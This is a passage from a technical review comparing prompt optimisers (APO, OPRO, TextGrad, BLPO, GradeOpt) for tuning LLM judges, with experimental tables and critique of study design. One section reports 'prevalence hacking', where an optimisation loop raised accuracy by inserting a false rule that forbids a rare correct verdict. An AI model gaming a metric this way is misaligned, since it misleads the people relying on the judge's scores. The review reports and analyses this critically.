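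The bandit is the easiest part to drop. Microsoft's version of *APO*, in its Agent Lightning library, keeps a beam of four prompts and generates four new ones from each. It scores all the candidates on validation examples, and its documentation mentions neither a bandit nor paraphrasing. It saves the best prompt from all rounds, so a bad round cannot lose it. By default it uses only 16 validation examples, so for a pass-or-fail judge one extra correct verdict raises the score by more than six percentage points. In *APRIL*, Zhong, Jiang and Khurshid (2025) also kept a beam when they tuned a prompt for writing Python functions. They combined the criticisms from all the training tasks into one text and ranked the candidates by their score on all of those tasks.

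Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) also dropped the beam in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They kept only the best prompt after each round and scored every candidate on 240 validation questions. They explain that the legal answers were long and expensive to judge, and that a single sequence of prompts is easier to analyse. They optimised the prompt used to write the answers and left the judge prompt fixed, so their results are not evidence about tuning a judge.

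In *Talk Less, Call Right*, Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul (2025) tried two automatic ways to rewrite prompts for game characters that can call software tools. The one they call "ProTeGi" is a single loop of up to ten rounds that criticises a sample of successes and failures and rewrites one prompt. The other is a plain rewrite by Claude Sonnet 4 without any examples. Their main results table has just one row for "APO", which scored 0.538, against 0.519 for the baseline and 0.571 for hand-written rules. They concluded that well-designed rules can beat more elaborate methods such as APO, but neither method they tried included APO's search over competing prompts.

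*GAAPO* (Sécheresse, Guilbert-Ly and Villedieu de Torcy, 2025) takes from APO only the part that generates new prompts and uses it as one of several sources of candidates in a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best prompts. A good result for the whole system is therefore weak evidence about APO alone.

Even the separate criticism step can be left out. In Pan and colleagues' study of image judges, the only printed template for updating a judge prompt goes straight from the wrong cases to a new prompt. They included at most ten errors in each update and report no beam width or bandit for their APO baseline. They ran every call at temperature 0, so a beam would have had little variety to choose from.

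## TextGrad: passing written feedback backwards

APO's optimiser model infers the prompt's faults directly from a group of errors. In TextGrad, the optimiser model first comments on the judge's answer, then uses that comment to work out how the prompt should change. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) takes this order from backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. Backpropagation starts with the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a change in each weight would affect the error. TextGrad passes comments backwards instead of numbers. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2025.

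The method is meant for any text that a program can evaluate. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used it to improve computer code, the written formulas of drug molecules and the settings of radiotherapy plans. Its main advantage is in systems where several models pass text to one another, because the comments can travel back through the whole chain. A judge with a single prompt is about the shortest possible chain, so it probably benefits less from this.

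### From the verdict back to the prompt

TextGrad treats each text in the system as a variable with a value (the text itself), a description of its role, and a record of the texts that produced it. The user marks which variables may change. For a judge, only the prompt may change, while the items and human labels stay fixed. The role description affects how the optimiser model edits a variable. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues described an answer as "the final numerical answer", the model cut it down to a number, but it kept the reasoning when the description mentioned reasoning.

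Write $a_i$ for the judge's answer to item $x_i$ under prompt $p$, and $y_i$ for the human label. One update on a batch of $b$ examples then has five steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_i &= f(x_i; p) && \text{the judge answers}\\
L_i &= \ell(a_i, y_i) && \text{the loss compares the answer with the label}\\
g_i &= \mathrm{LLM}(a_i, L_i) && \text{feedback on the answer}\\
h_i &= \mathrm{LLM}(p, x_i, a_i, g_i) && \text{feedback on the prompt}\\
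p' &= \mathrm{LLM}(p, h_1, \dots, h_b) && \text{the rewritten prompt}
\end{aligned}
$$

The loss measures how bad an answer is. It can be a number. In one example from TextGrad's documentation, a model counts seven vegetables instead of ten and receives a loss of 0 for accuracy. The loss can also be text, either from a template ("The judge passed this reply; the human raters failed it") or from another language model. A written loss suits a judge better because it shows which way the verdict was wrong.

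The third and fourth steps imitate the chain rule of calculus, which finds a weight's effect on the error by multiplying the weight's effect on the output by the output's effect on the error. Instead of multiplying, the optimiser model reads the comment on the answer before it comments on the prompt. TextGrad has no equivalent of a step size, so a single update can replace the entire prompt.

To combine the examples in a batch, TextGrad puts their comments one after another in the request for a rewrite. It doesn't average them or resolve contradictions, although its standard instructions warn the optimiser model that feedback may be noisy. Two further options change what the request contains:

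- **Momentum** adds the last few versions of the prompt. Momentum in ordinary training accumulates past gradients, whereas this option only lets the optimiser model see where the prompt has been. Unlike OPRO's list, it doesn't include scores.
- **Constraints** are rules for the rewrite in plain English, such as a required form for the last line of the answer. They make it less likely that a rewrite will break the judge's output format, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that models follow them less reliably as their number grows.

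In the prompt experiments, the program scored each updated prompt on the validation set and kept it only if it did better than the previous one.

```
prompt = starting prompt
best   = score of prompt on the validation set
repeat 12 times:
    for each of 3 random training examples:
        answer = the judge's answer under prompt
        loss   = comparison of answer with the human label
        g      = optimiser model's comment on answer, given loss
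        h      = optimiser model's comment on prompt, given answer and g
    new = optimiser model's rewrite of prompt, given all 3 comments h
    if new scores above best on the validation set:
        prompt, best = new, its score
return prompt
```

The check is easy to overlook because the paper's short code sample for prompt optimisation doesn't include it. It also accounts for nearly all the judge calls. With 100 validation examples, a run needs 36 judge calls for training and 1,300 for validation, plus 84 calls to the optimiser model. That is less than half of what a full APO run needs, mainly because TextGrad tests only one new prompt per update.

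### An update on the shop's judge

Suppose the shop keeps its 100 labelled replies for validation and draws batches from a separate training set. Its judge also writes a short explanation with each verdict. The first batch might produce these comments:

| Question and reply | Judge | Humans | Feedback on the judge's answer | Feedback on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When will my refund arrive?" "Thanks so much for asking! We value your patience." | Pass: "warm and attentive" | Fail | The explanation praises the tone and never checks for a date. | Define "helpful" as answering the question. |
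| "Can I return opened headphones?" "Yes, within 30 days." | Fail: "curt" | Pass | The reply answers the question, so its length should not count against it. | Make clear that a short answer can pass. |
| "Do you ship to Norway?" "Yes, for £8." | Pass: "gives the price" | Pass | None | None |

The optimiser model receives the comments in the last column and the conversations they refer to, then writes prompt D: "Pass the reply if it answers the customer's question, even briefly. Fail it if it does not, however polite it is."

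In the second update, the judge makes only one error. It wrongly passes "It depends on the item", a reply to a question about guarantees. The optimiser model then produces prompt E by adding the sentence "The reply must name the product or order concerned" to prompt D.

| Prompt | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 22 | 8 | 70 |
| D | 13 | 4 | 83 |
| E | 7 | 14 | 79 |

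E fails too many good short replies, so the validation check rejects it, and the third update starts again from D.

By luck, the batch for D contained one error of each kind. TextGrad draws examples at random, whether or not the judge got them right. A judge that is right 70% of the time will make no mistakes in about a third of batches of three ($0.7^3 = 0.34$), and the optimiser model then has nothing to correct. TextGrad's standard instructions are to give no feedback on a text that already works well, but this can fail. In the paper's sample request, a model had correctly counted eight animals, and the feedback was still that a shorter answer would let the checking program run faster.

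The three optimisers therefore give the optimiser model very different material for writing a new prompt:

| What the optimiser model sees | OPRO | APO | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompts | The 20 best | Only the current one | Only the current one, unless momentum is on |
| Scores of prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Labelled examples | 3 at random | 4 that the judge got wrong | 3 at random, right or wrong |
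| The judge's answers | No | Yes | Yes, with any explanation |
| Written feedback | None | A reason why the prompt caused the errors | Comments on each answer, then on the prompt |

A team can change most of these original settings. The judge's explanation may be the most useful thing TextGrad adds, because it can show that the judge was rewarding tone. However, the explanation doesn't reliably describe what caused the verdict, and APO could include it just as easily.

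### The original experiments

In 2024, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to improve prompts for GPT-3.5, a weaker and cheaper model. They ran 12 updates with batches of three, so each run saw at most 36 different training examples. The starting prompts told GPT-3.5 to think step by step. For comparison, they ran a method from DSPy, another package for optimising prompts, which searches for up to eight worked examples to include in the prompt. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

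| Task | Starting prompt | DSPy | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| Sorting words | 76.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 72.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

The gains on counting and maths are large. The three-point gain on sorting could easily be noise, because the counting and sorting test sets had only 100 questions each. The maths test had 1,319 questions. Adding DSPy's worked examples to TextGrad's maths prompt raised accuracy slightly further, to 82.1%.

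The improved maths prompt included instructions to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps and check each calculation. This is good general advice that a person could have written without seeing any training examples. A judge more often needs a specific rule that can only be learned from the labels, and these experiments don't test whether TextGrad finds such rules.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEVE*, ran TextGrad as a baseline for their own method. With GPT-3.5 still answering but three newer models giving the feedback in turn, TextGrad improved on the starting prompt in 25 of 30 combinations of task and feedback model. In the other five it made accuracy worse, by up to 7.2 points. They then repeated the comparison on four tasks with GPT-5.4 mini answering and GPT-5.4 as the optimiser model:

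| Task | Starting prompt | APO | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects (hard version) | 18.0 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| Recognising shapes (hard version) | 24.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 |
| Grade-school maths (corrected version) | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Data-science code | 27.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 |

TextGrad was far ahead of APO only on counting. All the scores on the first two tasks are even numbers, which would fit test sets of just 50 questions. On the other two tasks, with 1,009 and 800 test questions, the methods were practically equal.

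### Testing the gradient analogy

If written feedback worked like a gradient, its accuracy would matter, and passing it back in stages should produce better prompts than a single request. Melcer and colleagues tested both predictions in December 2025. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every role, on three sets of reasoning questions:

- GPQA Diamond, 198 multiple-choice science questions at expert level.
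- Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth.
- Multistep Arithmetic, a set of calculations with invented operators.

They used their own version of TextGrad rather than the package. It made three requests per update, for feedback on a batch of answers, feedback on the prompt and a new prompt. A normal run had ten updates with batches of three. In "naive" runs, each new prompt replaced the old one automatically. In "validated" runs, the optimiser model wrote three new prompts per update, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current prompt on a set of 50 validation questions. They did 30 runs of each naive configuration, but only five of each validated one because of the cost. Even so, they estimate that the tokens for the whole study cost about $42,500.

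#### One request instead of three

The first experiment replaced the three requests with one that contained the examples, the answers and their evaluations and asked directly for a new prompt. In naive runs on Web of Lies, the three-stage version did better ($p = 0.004$). On arithmetic the one-step version may have been better, but the result ($p = 0.030$) missed the threshold of 0.025, which allowed for two comparisons per dataset. There was no significant difference on GPQA or in any of the validated runs.

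The validated runs provide almost no evidence either way, because there were only five on each side. With so few runs, the test had a 12% chance of detecting a large difference (0.8 standard deviations), compared with 79% for 30 runs on each side. The naive runs do show that the separate stages aren't always an advantage, so a team tuning a judge has good reason to try the one-step request first, which is cheaper and simpler to debug.

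#### Wrong labels and missing labels

The second experiment used the deliberately wrong reference answers described in the section on OPRO. For GPQA, Melcer and colleagues marked the option after the correct one as the right answer. For Web of Lies they made up answers at random, and for arithmetic they added a random number between −10 and 10 to the correct answer. Labels like these would ruin a model in ordinary training, but none of the 12 comparisons showed a significant drop, which counts against the analogy.

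On Web of Lies, naive runs without labels did significantly worse than runs with correct labels, in both the three-stage version ($p < 0.0001$) and the one-step version ($p = 0.002$). It seems odd that leaving labels out was worse than using wrong ones. Perhaps the optimiser model can still infer from a wrong label what kind of answer the puzzle needs, and that the current approach is failing.

That second possibility would also fit the results of Xu and colleagues, who found that feedback is more useful when the answer was wrong. In one example, updating a prompt with 74.1% accuracy raised its accuracy to 88.9% when the update was based on a wrong answer, and lowered it to 38.5% when the update was based on a correct one. The drop to 38.5% is an extreme case. In full runs that used only correctly answered examples, final accuracy on three tasks was between 1.9 points below and 0.2 points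 above the starting prompt's, probably because each run kept the version that did best on validation questions.

Melcer and colleagues also tried asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any examples. The resulting prompts beat the starting prompt on GPQA and arithmetic, though feedback from examples improved arithmetic further and worked much better on Web of Lies. Any test of whether TextGrad improves a judge should include this simpler method for comparison, since part of the gain may not come from the labels.

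#### A hundred updates

With numerical gradients, many passes over a small training set usually lead to overfitting, in which training accuracy keeps rising while test accuracy stalls or falls. Melcer and colleagues ran 100 updates (ten passes) on 30 training questions, five times per dataset. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first. When they used consistently wrong labels in further runs, the updates never produced a prompt that reproduced the wrong answers. This is probably because a modern model writes a long and fairly complete prompt at the first update, which leaves little for later updates to add.

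Long runs can still make a prompt worse. In an example from Xu and colleagues, repeated updates on errors alone first raised accuracy to 88.9%, but after 12 updates the prompt had grown to over 1,000 tokens and accuracy had dropped to 73.2%. They blame special rules that help with hard cases but interfere with easy ones. Their main experiments used GPT-3.5 to answer the questions, which may have handled long prompts less well than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The two findings are compatible in any case, because a prompt can get worse without memorising its training examples.

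#### Why validation helped

A validation check could help by blocking bad rewrites or by giving the program several new prompts to choose from. In the main experiments, Melcer and colleagues found no significant benefit from validated selection, but each comparison had a statistical power of only 0.18. They therefore ran a larger test on Web of Lies, in a configuration where validation had seemed to help a lot, with 40 naive runs and 15 validated runs for each number of new prompts from one to five.

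When each update produced one new prompt, as in TextGrad's original check, validated runs were not significantly better than naive ones ($p = 0.44$). They were significantly better with five new prompts per update ($p = 0.001$), and accuracy tended to rise with the number of prompts. So most of the benefit in this case came from trying more candidates, which APO and OPRO already do. These results come from one configuration on one dataset, which is a narrow basis for a general rule, and Melcer and colleagues suspect that bad rewrites held back some of their 100-update runs.

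### The prompt that banned a rare answer

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies succeeded because of a false statement. In a small share of these puzzles, it is impossible to work out whether a particular person is lying, so the correct answer for that person is "unknown", but Claude gave that answer far too often. The prompt ran to dozens of lines. When Melcer and colleagues tested its sections separately, the one that stood out told the model that the puzzles always have definite answers and that it should never accept "unknown" prematurely.

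The instruction began with an error in the feedback. In this run, a second copy of the model, the critic, evaluated the answers without seeing the correct ones. It asserted that three people in a puzzle were all telling the truth, although the status of one of them was unknown. The comment on the answers generalised this to a claim that the puzzles are "designed to have definitive answers", the comment on the prompt repeated the claim, and the rewrite made it a rule. When the feedback contained the correct labels, the prompts usually gained a milder rule, such as trying several approaches before answering "unknown". The milder rule described the puzzles more accurately, but Claude still often gave up early and scored lower.

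Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking. It is a serious risk for judges because the rare verdict is often the one that matters. A search that scored prompts by macro-F1 instead of accuracy would be much less likely to keep a prompt that forbids the rare verdict.

The critic was itself an LLM judge, and Melcer and colleagues optimised its prompt too. They compared its evaluations with the correct answers and used the differences to rewrite its instructions. One version of the critic gave right-or-wrong verdicts, and another gave scores from 0 to 100. But they reported only how well the other model then solved the questions, not how often the critic was right. On Web of Lies, naive runs with the scoring critic produced worse prompts than runs with the correct answers ($p = 0.001$). The rest of the study is about solving problems, where a model may already be able to find the answer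 and only need a prompt telling it to be thorough.

### TextGrad on a judging task

Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, tested a TextGrad-style loop on a judge that rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They measured the judge's agreement with human experts by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both rank the summaries in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The starting instruction for each criterion was "Rate from 1 to 5". The loop could change only these instructions, so no rewrite could damage the output format.

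Darshan and Divekar got poor results with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the judge and a much larger model from the same family as the optimiser. They tried five ways of dividing the four criteria among the requests, each with and without a validation check, and averaged three runs of 12 updates. In six of the ten set-ups, no later prompt beat the starting prompt. The best result came from optimising and judging each criterion separately with a validation check, which raised the average correlation from 0.274 to 0.305. Without the check, the correlation in one set-up fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh update. Blocking bad rewrites clearly mattered here, unlike in the follow-up test on Web of Lies.

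Stronger models did much better. With DeepSeek v4 Flash as the judge and DeepSeek v4 Pro as the optimiser model, all five set-ups improved. Separate prompts for the four criteria rose from 0.287 to 0.403. A single prompt for all four improved less, but it started at about 0.38 and reached between 0.41 and 0.43, so it still performed better. These figures are for the best of 12 updates, so they somewhat overstate how well the optimiser did.

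To find out why joint optimisation improved less, Darshan and Divekar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate from 1 to 10 how closely each piece of feedback focused on one criterion. The average was 9.0 when the optimiser model dealt with one criterion per request and 3.7 when it dealt with all four at once. But when they put the best separately optimised instruction for each criterion into one prompt for the Qwen judge, the correlation was 0.220, below the 0.284 of the plain starting prompt. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four, and they suspect that the judge gave the longer one too much weight. A team that tunes its criteria separately therefore has to test the combined prompt again or run a separate judge call for each criterion.

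## The three optimisers compared on image-judging tasks

Most comparisons of prompt optimisers use reasoning problems or text classification. In February 2026, Pan and colleagues published what appears to be the only comparison of OPRO, APO and TextGrad on the same judging tasks. Their judges assessed images, so the results are less direct evidence for anyone tuning a text judge. Images also make it harder to learn from the judge's errors, because the optimiser model has to interpret many of them at once. Pan and colleagues designed their own method, BLPO, to address this, and used the other three optimisers as baselines.

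### Four tasks and three judges

The tasks came from four datasets with human labels:

| Dataset | What the judge decides | Starting prompt | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench | Whether an image is safe | "Is this ad image safe or unsafe?" | 110 |
| AGIN | How natural an AI-generated image looks | A request for a rating from 1 to 7 | 100 |
| SeeTRUE | Whether an image matches a text | "Is the image aligned with the text?" | 200 |
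| ImageReward | How well an image matches a text | The same question, with a score from 1 to 7 | 140 |

Each training set was the same size as the test set. The judges were three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-o3 was the optimiser model throughout, and every call used a temperature of 0. Each optimiser ran for at most five rounds, by which point Pan and colleagues had seen almost all runs converge. Each error set contained at most ten examples.

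The starting prompts left a lot of room for improvement because they did not define "unsafe" or explain what separates a 3 from a 4. Pan and colleagues did not test a careful rubric written by a person, or one that GPT-o3 wrote without seeing any errors. Any detailed instructions may therefore have achieved part of each optimiser's gain.

### How BLPO works

A multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, converts each image into many tokens. Pan and colleagues cite earlier findings that performance drops sharply when a request contains more than five to ten images, and in their own preliminary test, GPT-o3 wrote worse prompts as it received more images. Replacing the images with written descriptions uses fewer tokens, but a general description may leave out the detail that explains the error.

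Suppose a judge accepts a picture of two mugs for the text "three red mugs on a shelf", but human raters reject it. The optimiser model can't tell why they rejected it from the description "red mugs on a kitchen shelf", but it can add a rule about counting if the description reads "two red mugs".

BLPO (bi-level prompt optimisation) tunes two prompts in nested loops. The outer loop rewrites the judge prompt, while the inner loop improves the description prompt, which tells a model what to mention when it describes an image. These descriptions go only to the optimiser model, and the judge always receives the image itself.

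```
repeat for up to 5 rounds:                              (outer loop)
    batch   = up to 10 images that the judge got wrong
    history = [(current description prompt, its score)]
    repeat K times:                                     (inner loop)
        q     = new description prompt, written from history
        texts = descriptions of the batch under q
        new   = rewrite of the judge prompt, given texts,
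                human labels and the judge's verdicts
        score = how much new reduces the judge's loss on the batch
        add (q, score) to history
    judge prompt = the rewrite that the best q produced
```

The inner loop is much like OPRO, and the outer loop is closer to APO without its separate criticisms. If $p$ is the current judge prompt and $p'$ is the rewrite that results from description prompt $q$, then the score of $q$ on a batch of $b$ images is

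$$\text{score}(q; p) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i;p), y_i\big) - \ell\big(f(x_i;p'), y_i\big)\Big]$$

With a loss of 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, a description prompt scores 0.6 if its rewrite corrects six errors out of ten. Pan and colleagues define the batch as a sample of wrong verdicts, so a rewrite that corrects all ten gets the maximum score even if it turns many correct verdicts outside the batch into errors. The outer loop then adopts the best rewrite without testing it on other images.

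Pan and colleagues tested the value of the inner loop by running two reduced versions of BLPO with Scout as the judge. The average F1 over the four datasets was 0.47 with a fixed request to describe each image in detail, 0.51 when the current judge prompt guided the descriptions, and 0.54 with the full method. By the same calculation, OPRO averaged 0.51 with Scout and TextGrad 0.49, both higher than BLPO with generic descriptions.

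Some of BLPO's gain may come from having more judge prompts to choose from, as Melcer and colleagues found with TextGrad's validation check. Each new description prompt in BLPO's inner loop produces a new judge prompt, and the program keeps the best one. With five inner steps per round, about where performance levelled off, BLPO tests at least 25 judge prompts over five rounds, compared with five for a method that makes one rewrite per round.

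Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated these effects better in *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, although their task was answering questions about images. They kept the feedback's length constant and changed only its content. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 71.9% when the optimiser model had no access to the images, 72.2% with generic captions and 72.8% with descriptions written for the question. It reached 75.0% when the optimiser model also compared the descriptions with the wrong and correct answers and summarised the recurring mistakes. These results support the idea that generic captions help very little, and suggest that analysing many errors together helps more than the descriptions alone.

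### The scores

The table gives F1 on the test images. Elsewhere in the paper, Pan and colleagues call their measure macro-F1.

| Judge | Dataset | No optimisation | OPRO | APO | TextGrad | BLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | UnsafeBench | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Qwen | AGIN | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Qwen | SeeTRUE | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Qwen | ImageReward | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
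| Scout | UnsafeBench | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Scout | AGIN | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Scout | SeeTRUE | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Scout | ImageReward | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Maverick | UnsafeBench | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Maverick | AGIN | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Maverick | SeeTRUE | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
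| Maverick | ImageReward | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Calculated mean | | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Pan and colleagues do not average their results across tasks or rank the three baselines. The means in the last row, and the counts and averages that follow, are calculated here from their rounded scores.

Of the three baselines, TextGrad has the highest F1 in six of the 12 rows, OPRO in five and APO in one. In half of the rows, the winner leads by 0.02 or less, a difference of roughly two to four verdicts on test sets of this size. Ranking by accuracy gives the same totals, but the winner changes in three rows.

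TextGrad was the most consistent optimiser. It improved on the starting prompt's F1 in every row, while OPRO did so in ten rows and APO in nine. OPRO's gains varied more with the judge. On UnsafeBench, OPRO raised F1 by 0.18 with Scout but only 0.03 with Qwen, whereas TextGrad raised it by 0.08 with Scout and 0.13 with Qwen. A team choosing between the two on this dataset would therefore have reached a different answer depending on which judge it tested.

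APO has the lowest average of the three for every judge and every dataset, though it trails TextGrad by only 0.003 on ImageReward. About two fifths of its overall deficit comes from one row, the 0.06 for Scout on AGIN.

### Where BLPO's lead comes from

BLPO has the highest F1 in nine of the table's 12 rows and ties with TextGrad in the other three. Pan and colleagues emphasise its average lead of 8% over the second-best method on UnsafeBench. The scores in the table give an average lead of 0.07, most of it from one judge, Maverick, with which BLPO scored 0.89 and the best baseline 0.72. With Qwen and Scout, BLPO led by 0.02 each. Excluding the Maverick result on UnsafeBench, its average lead across the other 11 rows is about 0.015.

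Even BLPO's small lead with Scout is uncertain. Its F1 on UnsafeBench is 0.83 in the main results but 0.81 in the test of the reduced versions, with no explanation for the difference. At the lower figure, BLPO would tie with OPRO.

For Maverick, BLPO turned the one-line SeeTRUE question into a checklist. Under the checklist, an image matches only if every visible detail in the text is definitely correct. "Two" means exactly two, and the judge should ignore anything a picture can't show, such as thoughts or future events. BLPO also added a description of each score to the AGIN prompt, and an instruction to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. A person could have written much of this without labels, but labelled examples are the natural way to learn how strict the raters were.

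GPT-o3 was told to make minimal changes when rewriting the prompts and to leave out instructions about output format. It still expanded the one-line prompts into long rubrics, and in both the SeeTRUE and ImageReward prompts it told the judge to return a single digit. Teams that parse verdicts automatically should check for such additions.

### Were the baselines fair?

Yang and colleagues defined OPRO for tasks with text as both input and output, so Pan and colleagues had to adapt it to images. They don't explain how, and they print no prompts specific to OPRO or TextGrad. They call their version of APO "APO-image" because GPT-o3 received the original images. They argue that GPT-o3 handles this format badly, so APO's low scores may reflect the difficulty of reading ten images at once more than any fault in how it criticises errors. The apparent lack of beam search and the temperature of 0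 may also have lowered its scores.

The limit of five rounds doesn't equalise the budget either, because a round can produce anywhere from one new prompt to dozens. Liu and colleagues gave their baselines 20 steps each, but APO took 5.9 hours and TextGrad 2.1. *From Errors to Rules* (2026) compares APO with another optimiser that learns from errors, on eight text-classification datasets. APO made 11,533 model calls per run and the other optimiser 1,501, yet APO's average accuracy was slightly lower, at 83.5% against 84.7%. Pan and colleagues report no call counts, so their APO may have made far fewer calls than the original. For comparison, *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* allowed TextGrad 12 updates, the same number as in TextGrad's original prompt experiments.

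Pan and colleagues describe one "training/eval" set per task and no separate validation set, and they do not explain how they chose the final prompt for each baseline. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) lists the starting prompt, decoding settings, parsing rules, data splits and number of candidates among the details that strongly affect such results but often go unreported. When its optimiser was used to classify film reviews into five levels of sentiment, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.9% on the examples used to select prompts, but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on the test set. Any differences in how Pan and colleagues selected prompts for each optimiser could easily outweigh the small gaps between the optimisers' results.

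### Inconsistent rating scales

A more basic problem with the rating tasks is that Pan and colleagues report their scales inconsistently. In the main text, AGIN's labels run from 1 to 7 and ImageReward's from 1 to 5. In the appendix, the sampled AGIN images have scores from 1 to 5 and the ImageReward images from 1 to 7. Both starting prompts use a scale of 1 to 7.

If the appendix is right, the AGIN judge could give a 6 or a 7 but would always be wrong when it did. The reported accuracies are low enough to make this plausible. With 20 test images for each of five labels, a judge that always gave the same score from 1 to 5 would have an accuracy of 0.20. Qwen's accuracy was 0.08 with the starting prompt, 0.09 with OPRO, 0.06 with APO and 0.14 with BLPO. Only TextGrad, at 0.22, did better than a constant answer. An optimiser could therefore raise accuracy on this task just by making the judge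 give lower scores, without making it better at judging naturalness. BLPO's final AGIN prompt for Maverick still uses a seven-point scale, but its advice to prefer the lower score would help in this way.

F1 also doesn't measure how far a wrong rating is from the human one, so an F1 of 0.30 could come from a useful judge that is usually one point off, or from one whose ratings are nearly random.

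The bold type in Pan and colleagues' results is also misleading because it marks BLPO's accuracy for every combination of judge and dataset, even though TextGrad was more accurate with Qwen on AGIN (0.22 against 0.14) and APO was more accurate with Scout on ImageReward (0.37 against 0.36). They report ranges such as ±0.02 with the scores but don't specify how many runs these cover or whether they are standard deviations, so readers can't use them to tell which differences are real.

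The study is reasonable evidence that a few rounds of optimisation usually improve a judge whose initial prompt is one vague line. It gives no basis for choosing between OPRO and TextGrad, because their averages are practically equal. APO came third, but that result is for one adaptation for images and may not hold for the full method on text.

### Other comparisons that cover part of the question

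Liu and colleagues also compared all three optimisers on images, with more controlled conditions. They used the same starting prompts, data splits and optimiser model for each, with 150 training and 150 validation examples per benchmark, and averaged three runs. But the models were answering questions about medical scans, charts and photographs, and the labels were correct answers instead of human ratings. Mean accuracies on the eight main benchmarks, in per cent, were:

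| Model answering | OPRO | APO | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 62.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.4 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 50.9 | 53.5 | 53.1 |

Here OPRO came last with every model, and APO matched or beat TextGrad with three of the four. OPRO's eight-point deficit with Qwen3.5-4B comes mostly from the chart benchmark, where it averaged 25.1% with a standard deviation of 28.4 points, so at least one run must have failed badly. Without that benchmark, the deficit is under two points. On four further benchmarks, OPRO averaged 68.1%, close to APO's 69.0% and well above TextGrad's 63.3%.

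The prompts are a reason to be cautious about these rankings. On a benchmark that requires reading text in photographs, TextGrad's prompt instructed the model to ignore any text it couldn't verify by looking, and accuracy was 63.8%. OPRO's prompt, which instructed the model to imagine its mind as "a vast, still pond", reached 69.1%.

*GreenTEA* (2025) includes OPRO and APO, but not TextGrad, among its baselines. APO did better at labelling hate speech, the task closest to judging, with 85.7% against 83.3%. OPRO did better on the other three tasks, with its largest lead on grade-school maths (88.1% against 84.6%). The hate-speech scores have standard errors of about 1.5 and 2 points, so APO's lead could be due to chance.

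Studies of text judges have tended to include only one of the three optimisers. *HPSS* (2025) compares OPRO with a search designed for judges. Kleinkop and colleagues describe this search as varying parts of the prompt, such as the criteria, the scoring scale and the order of the components. In two groups of four results, OPRO's average correlation with human ratings was 0.51 and 0.69, while the specialised search's was 0.56 and 0.74. A search designed around the usual parts of a judge prompt may therefore do better than one that treats the prompt as a single block of text.

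*INSTAJUDGE* (Jang and Silavong, 2025) tested TextGrad at J.P. Morgan through AdalFlow, a software library that uses the method. GPT-4o judged answers from the bank's question-answering systems and topic labels for customer messages, on 11 quality measures in total. Optimising only the instructions improved agreement with human labels on ten of the 11 measures. DSPy's instruction optimiser improved agreement on seven, but its final scores were higher than AdalFlow's on eight. This was possible because the unoptimised judge usually did worse in AdalFlow, even though both libraries started from the same task instructions. The way a library formats the prompt can affect a comparison as much as the optimiser does.

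## Results on essays, short answers and chatbot replies

Pan and colleagues' image comparison appears to have no direct equivalent for text. The closest study is from November 2026, when Pu and colleagues tested APO on graders of essays and short answers while developing their own optimiser, RubricWorld. They compared APO with GradeOpt, which adapts APO to grading, and with GEPA, the usual baseline in newer studies, but did not include OPRO or TextGrad.

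### GradeOpt: APO adapted to grading

*A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization* (Chu, Shomer and colleagues, 2024) introduced GradeOpt, which grades short exam answers. Experts write the question, key concept and scoring rubric, and the optimiser edits only a list of extra rules at the end of the judge prompt. For one question about maths teaching, it added a rule giving full marks to answers that explain equal proportions and the conditions for them, even without evidence from the student's work.

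The judge first grades a batch of 64 answers. The optimiser model receives eight of the wrongly graded ones, explains each mistake and suggests rules, and a second request merges these into the list of rules. The program makes up to three updates per batch and works through up to five batches. Like APO, it keeps a beam of four prompts and chooses them with the UCB bandit rule, using Cohen's kappa as the score.

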